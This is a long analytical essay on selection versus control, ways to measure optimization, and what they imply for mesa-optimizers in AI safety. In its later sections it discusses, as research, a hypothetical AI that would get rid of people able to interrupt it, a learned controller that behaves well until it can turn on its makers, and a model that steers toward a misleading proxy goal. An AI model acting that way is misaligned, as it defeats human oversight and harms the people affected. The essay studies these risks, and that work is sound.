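John Wentworth argues that when people feel inclined to talk of selection and control, the right distinction is usually between searching in the territory and searching in a map. In his example, someone has a pile of rocks and wants the one whose mass comes closest to a reference weight without exceeding it. They could search in the territory by comparing each rock on a balance with the reference and with the best rock so far, keeping the better one each time. They could also search in a map by weighing all the rocks first, entering the masses in a spreadsheet, and doing the comparisons there. Both methods can use the same algorithm.

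A map takes effort to build, but it can serve many purposes. The same spreadsheet can be used to find the heaviest rock or a set of rocks with a given total mass. It also introduces new sources of error, such as a badly calibrated scale or a row matched to the wrong rock. The heater example has the same trade-off, since the formula for T(u) can be used tomorrow to find the u that gives 18 degrees without touching the heater, but it gives a wrong answer once someone opens a window. Some commenters doubted that the distinction is deep, since a map is also a physical thing and the information has only moved from one place to another.

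Wentworth's distinction and Demski's usually agree, but they can classify a case differently. Suppose the heater rule runs on the real room overnight, while the building is empty, and the occupants get only the final setting in the morning. The rule searches in the territory, using a thermometer and no model. But by Demski's test this is selection, because nobody sits through 15.5 degrees and only the final setting matters to the occupants. The same is true of the cosmetic cream, which the company tests on real skin, and of the imaginary teleporter, whose owner visits actual points in space and returns. *Control vs Selection* presents the teleporter as a standard case of selection, and because space is continuous, the teleporter is a selector over a continuous range.

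*On Goal-Models* (Richard Ngo, 2026) applies Demski's distinction to people. In Ngo's terms, a goal-model represents how an agent wants the world to be, much as a world-model represents how the agent thinks it is. A rocket locked onto a target checks whether it is on course and corrects, without calculating how bad it would be to miss in each direction. Ngo thinks that intelligent agents may steer in a similar way when they are close to their goals, but through spaces with far more dimensions. For example, the head of a company can steer it along a path of growth, while a school student who hopes to head a company is too far from that goal to steer and has to choose between plans.

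This suggests that selection is the outer loop, which picks the target, and control is the inner loop, which pursues it. Ngo then proposes that the outermost loop may instead be control, because people choose plans that fit their idea of who they are and keep adjusting their lives to preserve that idea.

A commenter objected that the student isn't selecting either, because the student will have only one career. A dancer who learns six dances, performs them all for a coach and keeps the one the coach likes best is closer to selection. The commenter's criterion is how much a process has to rely on a model to predict results. The dancer with six dances has to guess only whether the judges will share the coach's taste, while a dancer who picks one dance in advance also has to predict how well it will go. This criterion explains why choosing a career feels so unlike comparing finished products.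 Taken literally, though, it would wrongly make the adjuster the purest selector, because the adjuster has no model.

### When the control law is known

Demski presented control as what remains when evaluating options takes too many resources. An engineer who works on control systems replied in the comments that this is backwards, and that people search when they can't do the control theory. Heating a hot tub from 60 to 102 degrees Fahrenheit doesn't require trying out many patterns of switching the heater on and off, because no elaborate pattern will beat leaving it on while the water is too cold. The engineer compared search to estimating the area under a curve by adding up thin slices, and control theory to solving the integral exactly.

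The insulated room fits this account. Trying many correction factors would lead towards 0.618, while the algebra gives it at once. Demski answered that search works best when the situation is very well understood, as in chess, where all the rules are known and nothing is hidden. The engineer's view can accommodate chess, since a chess player knows the rules but lacks a way to do the mathematics. The engineer also admitted to having used search the day before to fix an overshooting actuator. Changing the values until the overshooting stopped took two minutes, whereas the analysis would have been long and easy to get wrong.

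This seems right as advice about when to search, but it works less well as an account of what makes something a selector. The solver uses an exact formula instead of search, but it computes one output in advance and never corrects anything, so having the formula doesn't make it a controller. The advice also applies equally to lists and continuous ranges. Nobody has a formula for the best move in chess, even though the number of positions is finite, while a one-line formula solves the insulated room, which has a continuum of options.

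### Selection and prediction

In *Optimisation*, Douglas, a researcher at the group ACS who works on agency and optimization, instead distinguishes behaviour by whether predictions guide it. A hacker who breaks into a secure system is guided by predictions of what will work, while bacteria become resistant to antibiotics without such predictions, because the others die. Behaviour also counts as predictive if the entity's designer made the predictions.

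That last clause puts an ordinary thermostat, which an engineer designed to keep rooms warm, on the predictive side with game-tree search. Demski would call the thermostat a controller and the search a selector, so Douglas's distinction cuts across Demski's instead of replacing it. Its purpose is also different. Douglas expects predictive processes to keep pursuing their goal in new circumstances, as far as their model of the world allows, and expects selection to produce things that often fail outside the conditions that shaped them.

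Commenters debated Douglas's classification of gradient descent as selection. One argued that it resembles natural selection in the ways that matter, because both move through a high-dimensional space by small local changes, with little or no foresight. Another added that natural selection has no mechanism for maintaining variety in a population, so variety can't be what distinguishes the two. A third proposed that training selects useful circuits already present in the random starting weights, but someone else replied that, as far as they knew, this was false.

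The commenter who objected to calling gradient descent selection wanted candidates, acceptance and rejection. Simulated annealing on a network's weights has all three, and an evolutionary method also maintains a population. Nobody in this exchange argued that gradient descent fails to be selection because weights vary continuously. Whether it qualifies is a fair question, but the answer depends on how it uses slopes.

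Some commenters doubted that prediction and selection are alternatives, because a predictive process often works by simulating several futures and choosing the best, as model predictive control does.

### Two kinds of analysis

Demski ended by wondering whether selection and control are kinds of process or kinds of analysis. Machine learning researchers look at a training algorithm from outside when they ask how well the network it produced will do on new data. Seen this way, the algorithm has only one attempt, like a missile. Decision theorists look at a controller from inside when they describe its beliefs, its goals and the options open to it, even if nothing in the machinery corresponds to these. They treat the controller's problem as one they could solve by comparing options.

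Some readers went further and attributed the whole difference to the observer. One suggested that the same process looks like search to somebody who pictures a fixed external world, and like control to somebody who pictures actions changing it. Another pointed out that a neural network has no labels marking which part is the planner. On this view, the useful question is when describing a system in terms of search or goals helps predict its behavior. Eliezer Yudkowsky's reference entry *Optimization* similarly describes the broader notion of optimization as "a viewpoint we take on a process".

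The heater example supports much of this. Someone who saw only the rule and the list of settings (0.5, 0.61, 0.666 and so on) could not tell whether they came from the simulation or the room. To classify the run as selection or control, we have to know what it was for and who was affected. People can reasonably disagree about that, as they do about evolution. For a controller, they also have to choose what else it might have done, and that choice affects any measurement of how well it did.

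Treating the run on the occupied room as a search doesn't change what happened there. An analyst who does so could accurately report that the run found a setting within a fraction of a percent of the best one, but the report would omit that the people inside had started the day at 15.5 degrees.

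## Measuring optimization when options cannot be counted

To judge how well a controller did, we have to decide what else it could have done. Selectors raise a similar problem. Finding the best of a thousand options seems a greater achievement than finding the best of ten, but we can't count the options in a continuous range. So even if a selector can work without a list of its options, we may need one to measure how much it has optimized.

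### Bits of optimization

*Measuring Optimization Power* supplies the standard formula. If the options at least as good as the one a process reached fill a share s of the space, the amount of optimization in bits is

−log₂ s.

A process that finds the best of 1,024 options has hit a target that makes up 1/1,024 of the space. It scores 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. The second-best option scores 9 bits, because two options are at least that good, and the worst scores 0. Each extra bit means the target is half as large. The reference entry *Optimization* scores a one-in-a-million result at 19.9 bits.

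### Infinite lists and continuous ranges

Counting gives the share when the space is finite. For an infinite list, we would need a probability that treats every entry alike, and standard probability theory doesn't allow one. It is countably additive, which means that the probabilities of all the entries on a list must add up to the probability of the whole list, here 1. Suppose that each whole number had the same probability p. If p were above zero, the probabilities of finitely many numbers would already add up to more than 1, and if p were zero, the probabilities of all the numbers would add up to 0.

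The proof requires only that the options fit on an infinite list, so it applies to both the fractions from 0 to 1 and the computable numbers.

Taking a limit doesn't help much, because the result depends on the order in which the options are listed. Among the first n whole numbers, the share of even ones approaches a half as n grows. But the list 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6, … also contains every whole number exactly once, and on that list the share approaches a third. Unequal weights such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … add up to 1, but then the size of a target depends on where its members come in the list.

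The range from 0 to 1 avoids this problem because length can serve as the measure. The whole range has length 1, and any two stretches of the same length get the same share. Each single point has length 0, as in the failed attempt above, but the points can't be put in a list, so countable additivity doesn't force the total to be 0. In this respect a continuum is easier to handle than an infinite list, provided it is bounded. If the heater's knob had no upper end, the stretches from 0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and so on would form an infinite list of equal parts, and the proof would apply again.

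Measuring options by length creates a different difficulty, because the score grows without limit as the choice approaches the optimum. The simulator's setting of 0.71 scores 7.4 bits, since the settings at least as good run from about 0.7042 to 0.71. With steps of 0.001, the simulator chooses 0.707, which scores 12.2 bits. The solver's exact answer, 1/√2, scores infinitely many bits because the set of settings at least as good has length 0. On a 16-bit knob, the best of the 65,536 codes scores 16 bits by counting, but the same voltage scores 19.3 bits by length in the continuous range.

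A tolerance avoids an infinite score. If nobody in the room can feel a difference of 0.1 degrees, all settings that bring the room within 0.1 degrees of 21 can rank as equally good. They form a band of positive length, so each setting in it gets the same finite score.

### Voltage or power

The fraction of the dial's range that the band fills depends on whether the dial is marked in power or voltage. The room's temperature is 10 + 22u², where u is the voltage and u² the power, each as a fraction of its maximum. The temperature is within 0.1 degrees of 21 when u² is within 0.1/22 of 1/2. On a dial marked in power, the band fills 0.2/22, or 1/110, of the range, which gives 6.78 bits. On a dial marked in voltage, the same band runs from about 0.7039 to 0.7103, or about 0.00643 of the range, which gives 7.28 bits.

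The heater, the room and the final temperature are the same in both cases. A manufacturer could build a dial for fine adjustment that devotes half its travel to the band, and hitting the band would then score 1 bit. The score also depends on the dial's limits. If a stronger supply let the voltage dial run from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, the score would rise to 10.6 bits, although nobody would want the added settings.

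Finite knobs have the same problem as continuous ones. With 16-bit codes spaced evenly in voltage, 422 of the 65,536 codes fall in the band, which again gives 7.28 bits. With codes spaced evenly in power, 595 do, which again gives 6.78 bits. Counting gives every code equal weight, which is itself a choice of measure, though an easy one to overlook.

Daniel Herrmann and colleagues (2022) point out in *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* that an arbitrary system has no canonical notion of size. They use a probability measure, but doubt that a target has to be small. If the probabilities are someone's actual beliefs, and that person knows an optimizer is at work, they will assign the target a high probability, so it won't be small by that measure.

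A commenter suggested using entropy instead, arguing that a stronger optimizer leaves less uncertainty about where things will end up. Herrmann and colleagues replied that entropy moves the choice elsewhere. Differential entropy, the most natural extension of entropy to continuous quantities, can be negative and changes with the coordinates. A quantity equally likely to be anywhere in an interval of width w has a differential entropy of log₂ w bits, so a knob set at random on the power dial has an entropy of 0 bits. But random power makes high voltages more likely than low ones, so the same knob described by its voltage has an entropy of −0.28 bits.

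Relative entropy measures how far one distribution departs from a reference distribution. It is the same on both dials if we convert the reference too. But the value depends on which reference we choose. A device that always lands in the band scores about 6.78 bits if the reference makes equal stretches of power equally likely, and about 7.28 bits if it makes equal stretches of voltage equally likely.

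### Flint's optimizing systems

We may be able to recognize optimization without measuring improbability. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) focuses mainly on robustness. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so despite disturbances along the way.

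Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent on (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, it still reaches the same answer. Likewise, builders replace a wall somebody removed overnight. A satellite knocked off course stays in its new orbit, so it isn't an optimizing system. Flint considers whole systems and doesn't require a division between the thing that optimizes and the thing it works on, so a growing tree counts even though no part of it does the optimizing.

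None of this requires listing options or even trying them, and selectors and controllers can both qualify. The heater rule recovers when its setting is overwritten in the simulation, and the adjuster recovers when someone turns the knob in the real room.

Flint's definition still depends on size, because it requires the target set to be small. This requirement excludes the bottle cap, whose target set (the water is in the bottle) is no smaller than its basin. It also excludes the universe as a whole, which drifts towards disorder, because nearly all possible configurations are already disordered. But Flint doesn't say how small the target set must be. One commenter asked whether a set with one configuration fewer than the whole space would qualify. On a continuous dial, removing one point doesn't change the length.

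Whether something counts as an optimizing system can also depend on the choice of target. Another reader pointed out that air resistance will eventually bring most satellites down, so a satellite does count as one if the target is wreckage on the ground.

One objection in a review posted under the essay is that Flint's target set divides outcomes into good and bad, whereas preferences usually come in degrees. Another is that the clause about disturbances is redundant, because a system pushed elsewhere in its basin is starting again from another point in it. On this view, the definition amounts to what mathematicians call an attractor.

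Optimizers that produce their answer in one step are a further problem. A program that finds the lowest point of a convex function by solving an equation doesn't go through a series of worse answers first, and it may have no initial guess to compare with the result. Someone defending Flint suggested using the computer's initial state as the starting point. The critic replied that the target states might then lie entirely outside the set of starting states, but Flint's definition requires them to be part of that set.

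The solver divides 11 by 22 and takes the square root of the result. If someone changes the 0.5 in memory to 0.6 before the last step, the solver outputs 0.775 and the room goes to 23.2 degrees. Its square-root routine would recover from a disturbed estimate, much as Flint's program does, but the solver as a whole would not recover from the changed value. So the solver scores infinitely many bits by Yudkowsky's formula but hardly counts as an optimizing system by Flint's definition.

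### Rare and good

People often explain a one-in-a-million result as one that would take a million random tries to match. Stuart Armstrong (2012), in *How to measure optimisation power*, asked what counts as a random try. With the heater, a thousand random turns of the voltage dial hit the band about six times, and a thousand random turns of the power dial hit it about nine times. Both bit scores are correct, but each compares the result with a different kind of random try.

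Armstrong also objected that the formula measures how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. An AI might find a solution ten thousand bits rarer than the best human one but only slightly better, and such an AI "is not one to fear". Without the tolerance, improving the heater's accuracy from 0.1 degrees to 0.0001 adds about 10 bits, though no one in the room would notice the difference. Some commenters thought this result was correct, because the problem offers little room for improvement.

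Bits also don't reflect how much work a problem takes. A commenter on Armstrong's post compared subtraction with finding truth values that make a complicated logical formula true. The chance of guessing the answer can be the same in both, so a pocket calculator could score as high as a machine that solves very hard logic problems. In a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*, another reader felt that finding the highest of many peaks takes more power than climbing a single hill, even if the two summits are equally rare. The reply was that the formula only integrates over a measure and isn't meant to describe how the space is structured for a particular kind of search. The formula therefore doesn't distinguish a smooth option space from a jumbled one, so the best code on a 16-bit knob scores 16 bits whether binary search finds it quickly or a program has to try every code.

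One critic objected that exhaustive search gets the highest possible score if given unlimited time. Armstrong's side answered that the score applies to a whole system, including its hardware and deadline. An AI that will be destroyed in a year therefore scores zero if its exhaustive search needs longer than that.

### What would have happened anyway

Yudkowsky's post does say which measure it has in mind, namely one that describes how likely the outcomes are in the absence of optimization. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes this explicit with a default distribution, which represents what we expect if we do nothing or take some default action. The score of an outcome x is then

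−log₂ (the default probability of an outcome at least as good as x).

Two bits of optimization mean that an outcome at least this good had a 1 in 4 chance of happening by default. The default distribution doesn't have to be uniform, so the formula also works for infinite lists of options. It also resolves the choice between measuring by voltage and measuring by power, provided we know how the dial would otherwise have been set. If the voltage dial would have been spun at random, the answer is 7.28 bits.

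The difficulty now is finding the default. One example in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* is a robot that tidies a room. If the room had a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, a tidy room counts as 11 bits of optimization. A critic found it odd that the robot's strength should depend on anyone's probabilities, since a person who knew everything would be sure of the outcome. The reply was that the comparison could be a controlled experiment with two identical messy rooms and the robot in only one. Another commenter wasn't satisfied, because getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and working out the right default for each place seemed to be the whole problem.

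The formula also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. One repair is to measure utility from the worst outcome and calculate what share of the expected utility under the default is due to the outcome being scored and those that rank as high or higher. However, adding a terrible outcome can then change the scores, even if it has no chance of happening. If it is bad enough, the differences between the possible outcomes barely affect the scores, which end up close to those of the original formula.

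Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) looked for something better in *Optimisation Measures*. They assumed finitely many outcomes and listed what a good measure should do:

- It should vary continuously.
- Multiplying all utilities by a positive number should not change it.
- Adding a constant to all utilities should not change it either.
- It should be zero when expected utility is the same as under the default.
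- It should rise whenever expected utility rises.
- It should be an average of scores for individual outcomes.

They proved that any measure that satisfies all six conditions is just expected utility, shifted and rescaled. They took this as evidence that one of the conditions must be dropped.

A proposal by Scott Garrabrant drops the averaging. It scores an action by the smallest relative entropy, measured from the default, of any distribution that does at least as well as the action. Suppose the heater's default is a random turn of the power dial, and all that matters is whether the room ends up in the band. A device that always hits the band scores 6.78 bits under both Garrabrant's method and Yudkowsky's formula. A device that hits it half the time averages 3.39 bits under Yudkowsky's formula and scores 2.40 under Garrabrant's method. A random turn of the dial involves no optimization,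 and it scores exactly 0 under Garrabrant's method but averages 0.06 bits under Yudkowsky's formula.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces a related quantity called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It adapts a framework from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour, and can measure goal-directedness towards a known utility function or a class of utility functions.

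### Baselines for selectors and controllers

Selectors usually make the default easier to find. The simulator can score any setting, so we can draw 10,000 random settings on the voltage dial, run them through the formula and find that about 64 land in the band. This requires a rule for drawing settings, but not a list of them. For neural network training, a natural rule is to draw weights the way training initializes them. Sampling is impractical there because, for a large network, we would almost certainly never draw one as good as the trained version.

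A controller has no pool of options to draw from, because it acts only once in each situation. Alex Altair worked through the problem in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012). "In the absence of" an optimizer could mean that its matter is gone, that it is present but does nothing, or that it never existed. Defining the alternative is manageable for an AI in a box but hard for evolution or a forest fire.

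One commenter proposed replacing the optimizer's output with random noise. An AI with a one-gigabit connection could send any of 2^1,000,000,000 signals in a second, and treating them as equally likely would give a baseline. The reply raised several objections, one of them that forest fires, natural selection and car factories have no clear boundaries or "enumerable output channels". The main obstacle seems to be the lack of clear boundaries rather than the inability to list the outputs. The settings of the heater's knob are continuous and cannot all be listed, yet a random setting is easy to define. A program could list the possible genomes, but it would still be unclear what counts as the output of natural selection.

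Random output can also be a strange way to represent doing nothing. A car with random steering and acceleration hits things, so a parked car that simply stays where it is looks like a skilled optimizer by comparison.

The adjuster shows how much can hang on the choice. Suppose it has brought the room to within 0.1 degrees of 21.

| Without the adjuster | Chance of being in the band | Score |
|---|---|---|
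| The heater is off | 0 | infinite |
| The knob is at a random voltage | about 0.00643 | 7.28 bits |
| The knob is at a random power | 1/110 | 6.78 bits |
| The knob is still at 0.71 from yesterday | 1 | 0 bits |

A controller's results also extend over time. Suppose the adjuster keeps the room in the band for eight hourly readings. The whole day is worth 7.28 bits if the alternative is a knob set once at a random voltage and left alone. It is worth eight times as much, about 58 bits, if the knob is instead reset at random every hour and the room settles before each reading. This choice of alternative doesn't arise for the simulator, because only its final output counts.

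To deal with such cases, Herrmann and colleagues assign probabilities to whole histories of a system instead of single states. Here it makes a technical difference whether moments of time, rather than options, are countable. A standard construction gives probabilities to the events they need when time comes in countably many steps, but when time is continuous, it can't assign any probability to the set of all continuous histories. Herrmann and colleagues avoid this problem by admitting only continuous histories from the start, which excludes no possible history of a room whose temperature never jumps.

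## Whether AI safety concepts depend on enumerability

Safety researchers rarely need to measure how much a trained model optimizes. They use the idea of an optimizer to predict what kinds of models will result from training, how those models will behave in new situations and what to look for inside them. For each of these uses, it may matter whether the model is a selector or a controller. Whether it matters if the model's options are enumerable is a separate question.

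### Which models count as mesa-optimizers

A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that searches internally, so which models qualify depends on which of the three definitions of search we use.

| What the trained model does | Listing definition | Candidate definition | Generality definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches a tree of moves | in, if the tree holds every plan | in | in, if it can take other objectives |
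| Improves a plan by gradient descent | out | in, but barely if it takes few steps | in, if it can take other objectives |
| Solves an equation for the best action | out | out | in, if it can solve many kinds |
| Deliberates as people do | out | barely in | in |
| Follows if-then rules | out | out | out |

Making the options continuous changes only the listing column. A tree planner that chooses steering angles no longer meets the listing definition, but it can still try a sample of angles and accept a new objective.

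Hubinger and colleagues cannot have meant the listing definition. One of their examples of a learned optimizer is the Universal Planning Network, which plans by using gradient descent to adjust continuous numbers. Gradient descent is also their standard example of a base optimizer, the process that trains the model.

The choice between the candidate and generality definitions matters more. In the comments on *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov considered a network that takes five steps of gradient descent over a billion numbers and then acts. Vendrov wouldn't call it very search-like, because whatever set up the starting point and the error signal did most of the optimizing. John Wentworth defines search as general problem solving, so the number of steps doesn't matter under his definition.

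The meaning of "mesa-optimizer" needed clarifying even within the 2019 team. In an exchange collected in *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*, Vladimir Mikulik asked Evan Hubinger whether the term meant a system that literally searches or something looser. Hubinger meant a system that mechanistically implements search. He thought humans probably count, though not as central examples, and that a bag of heuristics probably doesn't, unless the heuristics guide some kind of planning.

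### Solving a problem and steering the world

Joar Skalse's *Two senses of "optimizer"* (2019) describes a further ambiguity in the word. "Optimizer" can mean a system that solves a computational optimization problem or one that reliably pushes its environment in some direction. Skalse gives examples of systems that are one but not the other.

A linear program solver only solves problems. Suppose that the two adjoining rooms from the earlier example must reach at least 21 and 17 degrees on as little power as possible. The solver has to minimize p + q subject to

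20p + 4q ≥ 11
4p + 20q ≥ 7.

Adding the two conditions gives 24(p + q) ≥ 18, so the total must be at least 0.75, and p = 0.5 with q = 0.25 achieves that minimum. The solver prints these numbers, but both rooms stay at 10 degrees if nobody has connected it to the heaters.

A simple reinforcement learning agent keeps a table with a score for each action in each situation, adjusts the scores as rewards come in, and takes the action with the highest score. Over time, it consistently pushes its environment towards reward, but Skalse doesn't count it as running an optimization algorithm inside. Its actions fit in a table, while the solver's options fill a continuous region. So in this example, having a list of options doesn't indicate an internal optimizer, and if anything suggests the opposite.

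In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom imagines software with a very sophisticated method of searching for solutions. Its plan for the search might include first acquiring more computing power and getting rid of people who could interrupt it. Skalse objects that this argument moves from a system that solves problems to one that acts on the world without explaining the step. A program that solves enormous linear programs very fast is different from one that also tries to stop people from switching it off, and the first may even be the better solver.

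Several commenters tried to fill the gap. One argued that every running program is a physical process and so already acts on its surroundings. That doesn't seem to be enough, since a program can warm the air around a computer without systematically bringing about a particular state of the world. Another suggested that a program looking for the fastest way to get an answer might consider running other programs, and that the fastest of these might hack a bank account and buy better hardware. A third pointed out that training can change a model from outside, so a model that merely solves problems early in training may steer the world later.

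Demski commented that Skalse's distinction is pretty much the one between selection and control. If so, it matters for Bostrom's argument, because a powerful selector need not be a controller. But being able to list the options doesn't bring a selector any closer to being a controller. Skalse's other example of a pure problem solver is a SAT solver, which looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. There are finitely many combinations of values, and a SAT solver is no closer to steering the world than the linear program solver is.

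### Behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

The 2019 definition covers selectors and leaves out controllers, a choice Demski had questioned. Mikulik replied that selectors seem to behave more coherently in unfamiliar situations. A selector given a very different input will still pick an output that scores well on its objective, because that is how selectors work. A controller seems more likely to stop working altogether. Mikulik had "fairly low confidence" in this argument and added that behaviour causes the damage, so a distinction based purely on behaviour would be better. The team had not managed to find one.

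The heater shows both what is right in the argument and where it goes wrong. Suppose someone replaces the heater with a cooler, so that the room is at 30 degrees with the knob at 0 and

T(u) = 30 − 22u².

The adjuster starts at 0.5, measures 24.5 degrees and lowers the setting because the room is too warm. This warms the room further, so the adjuster keeps lowering the setting until the cooler is off and the room is at 30 degrees. Once the simulator has the new formula, it tries its 101 settings and picks 0.64, which gives 20.99 degrees. So far the example supports Mikulik.

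But the solver also copes. In general form, if T(u) = b + ru² and the target is t, it computes

u = √((t − b)/r).

With b = 30 and r = −22 this is √(9/22), or about 0.64, and the solver still has not tried any settings. The simulator and the solver both have an accurate model and an explicit target, which is enough to explain their success. Both fail if nobody updates the formula. In the earlier example with the open window, only the adjuster reached 21 degrees. All of this also holds if the knob has 101 positions instead of a continuous range.

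Demski's counterexample, the guided missile that represents its target in a model of the world but plans by formula, has the same structure as the solver. Demski agreed that a learned controller with no selection inside seems more likely to be incoherent in unfamiliar situations, but thought that missile-like controllers could be coherent and simple. They might also survive a safety measure designed to prevent mesa-optimizers. If the measure limited the processing power available for internal search, it wouldn't affect a model that doesn't search.

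Mikulik doubted that this extends to harder tasks. A missile that has to choose a good target and find a route past countermeasures would probably need some kind of search. AlphaStar plays the strategy game StarCraft II well without built-in search, but Mikulik couldn't rule out that it had learned to search internally. How much a system can do without searching is an empirical question, and it is hard to settle while people disagree about what counts as search.

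Hubinger and colleagues expected a mesa-optimizer to pursue its own objective more robustly in new conditions because it computes its behaviour directly from that objective. But they note in a footnote that they only assume search is enough to produce a coherent objective, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

In *Malign generalization without internal search*, Matthew Barnett gives an example of a model that competently goes to the wrong place without doing any search. A reinforcement learning agent is trained to land a spacecraft on the moon. The landing pad is always red during training, and the agent learns three rules. If red ground is to the left, it runs the left thruster at 45 percent and the right one at 50 percent. If red ground is to the right, it swaps the two numbers. If red ground is directly below, it runs both at 35 percent. Later, the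 landing pad is blue and a nearby crater is red, so the agent steers to the crater and lands in it.

These rules use three pairs of thrust settings, which can be listed. If we replaced them with a rule that made the difference in thrust proportional to the distance from the red ground, the agent would choose from a continuous range and still land in the crater.

Barnett anticipated the objection that only models that search could be competent enough to cause a catastrophe, and answered that the rules could call on powerful subroutines, such as one that proves theorems or finds the fastest route to Paris. Some of these would search, but the fault would lie in the rules that decide when to call them. This argument weakens the claim that misalignment has to be inside a search, but gives less support to the claim that a model could be dangerous without any search. Hubinger replied that a model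 probably does need optimization before its capabilities are robust enough to pose a serious risk, but was "pretty uncertain".

### Short programs and fixed budgets

Hubinger and colleagues argue that training could produce a model that searches because some tasks require a very complex policy, training tends to favour simple models, and a search procedure is a short way to describe a complex policy. In their example, a model has to get through one long maze. A general method for solving mazes is shorter than a list of every turn, so training that favours short descriptions might find the general method even though the model only ever sees one maze.

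They also give a small mathematical model of why varied tasks should encourage search. Suppose that there are N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. The training process has P bits of optimization to spend, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Building a model that can do x bits of optimizing for itself costs f(x) of those bits. Training spreads the rest over all N situations, while the model can apply its own x bits in full to whichever situation it is in. The total for each situation is

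(P − f(x))/N + x.

For example, let P = 100 and f(x) = x². With two kinds of situation, the best x is 1, so training does nearly all the optimizing itself. With ten kinds the best x is 5, and with twenty it is 10, at which point the whole budget goes to building the model's own ability to optimize. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. The toy model doesn't assume a list of options, since a range that has a length can be halved just as a list can.

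However, a short policy need not involve search. A table of the heater's best setting for every target from 10 to 32 degrees, in steps of a hundredth, has 2,201 entries. The simulator replaces the table with a few lines of code, but the solver needs only one line. Where a formula exists, pressure for brevity favours it. The compression argument is more convincing for mazes and chess, where nobody has a formula.

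Vendrov objects in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* that the usual measure of a program's simplicity counts its length and ignores how long it runs. His example is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it until it happens to be in order. It may be the shortest sorting program, but sorting ten items takes more than 3.6 million shuffles on average. A neural network can't run longer to make up for a shorter program, because its designers fix the amount of computation in advance. In Vendrov's illustration, training looks for the best approximate solution that fits into 50 sequential steps, with 100 million multiplications and additions per step and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Search would use up computation that could otherwise go toward a better policy, so training may produce a loose collection of heuristics instead.

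Hubinger and colleagues had already predicted part of this. They wrote that penalizing a model's running time should make mesa-optimizers less likely, because the penalty favors working out useful heuristics during training.

Vendrov allows for exceptions. Search may still work better in tasks with few shortcuts, such as randomly generated mazes. Evolution may have favoured search in humans because a genome is too small to specify a brain in detail, and some future training method could have a similar bottleneck. The objection also doesn't apply to controllers, which training might well produce.

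One commenter offered another defence of the compression argument, suggesting that simple behaviours may correspond to larger regions of the space of weights, so training from a random point would be more likely to end up with one. Vendrov replied that some assumption is missing, since a model that consists of a single square matrix generally has no description shorter than the matrix. The commenter's version compares regions by volume, so it needs a measure on the weights but doesn't require listing them.

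Wentworth responded to Vendrov with two further reasons to expect search. One is that some heuristics are useful for a great many goals. In a maze, a planner can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit as a rough guide, and the same heuristic works for any other destination. The other is that search is recursive, so a model that has learned a search routine can break a problem into smaller ones and reuse the routine on each. If he is right, the benefit of a search routine can far outweigh the share of a fixed budget it uses.

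Part of this disagreement is about terminology, since Vendrov's objection applies most strongly to models that try large numbers of candidates, while Wentworth defends general problem solving, which may try very few. The rest is about what training does, which experiments on trained networks can address. Whether the options are countable makes no difference to how much computation is needed. Binary search takes little computation on both the continuous knob and the 16-bit one, while no feasible amount of computation would let a model try every state of even a modest block of weights, although there are finitely many.

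### Changing what a model searches for

Wentworth suggests that if trained models do contain a general search process, researchers could use interpretability tools, which translate a network's internal workings into terms people can understand, to locate that process and the place where the model represents its target. They could then put a different target there, which he calls retargeting the search. Someone would still have to decide what the new target should be, but the model would no longer pursue some other goal it had picked up in training.

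The simulator is easy to retarget. If we change the stored 21 to 18, it tries the same 101 settings and outputs the one that comes closest to 18 degrees. The solver is just as easy to retarget, though it doesn't try out any settings. So is the adjuster, and household thermostats have a dial for this purpose. The method needs an objective that is separate from the rest of the machinery, but it doesn't need a list of options or, in these simple cases, even a selector.

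Barnett's lander has no such dial. Its goal, if it has one, is spread over three rules that mention red ground. Someone could rewrite all three to refer to the flags on either side of the pad instead. Hubinger thought simple rules like these would be quite easy to find and understand. Barnett expected trouble once the rules are nested and repeat within larger loops, because a tool that looks for a search and its objective would be looking for something that isn't there.

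A critic of Wentworth's proposal raised a different difficulty. A model that can do 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It may generate ten good plans, or a million, and choose among those, but then most of the optimization happens in generating the plans, and the heuristics that generate them may be specific to the old goal.

For example, suppose the simulator has only had targets near 21 degrees and, to save time, tries only settings from 0.6 to 0.8. If we change its target to 12 degrees, the right setting is about 0.30, but the simulator outputs 0.6 and the room goes to 17.9 degrees. The simulator fails even though its objective was separate and we changed it correctly, because its candidates were chosen for the old objective.

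Wentworth replied that many heuristics, such as straight-line distance, depend on the environment and not on the goal. He also compared the proposal to giving a person a new job. The same employee can find housing for visitors, ship books abroad and run an online event, so something in that person must accept new targets. A model would presumably set targets for its own subproblems in the same way, and only the outermost target would need changing. The critic accepted that a trained model could be built like this but still expected most systems to be tuned more closely to what they were trained on and to rely less on search.

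The kind of search matters for retargeting, which works best on search that is general in Wentworth's sense. A process that tries thousands of candidates but has heuristics for only one goal may be harder to redirect than a formula.

### Inspecting the model or testing its behaviour

The best reason to care about a model's internal structure is that its behaviour in training may not reveal which goal it pursues. A model with the right goal and a model whose goal merely coincides with it in training produce the same outputs until conditions change. To tell them apart before then by looking inside, researchers need to know what to look for, and "a search process with an objective" is at least definite.

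Demski gives a related reason in *Selection vs Control*, which is that a powerful controller with no selection inside might be severely misaligned but wouldn't explicitly plan to behave well only until it could safely turn on its makers. If this is correct, finding explicit planning in a system gives inspectors a reason to worry about this specific kind of failure, though Demski cautions that no one understands mesa-optimizers well.

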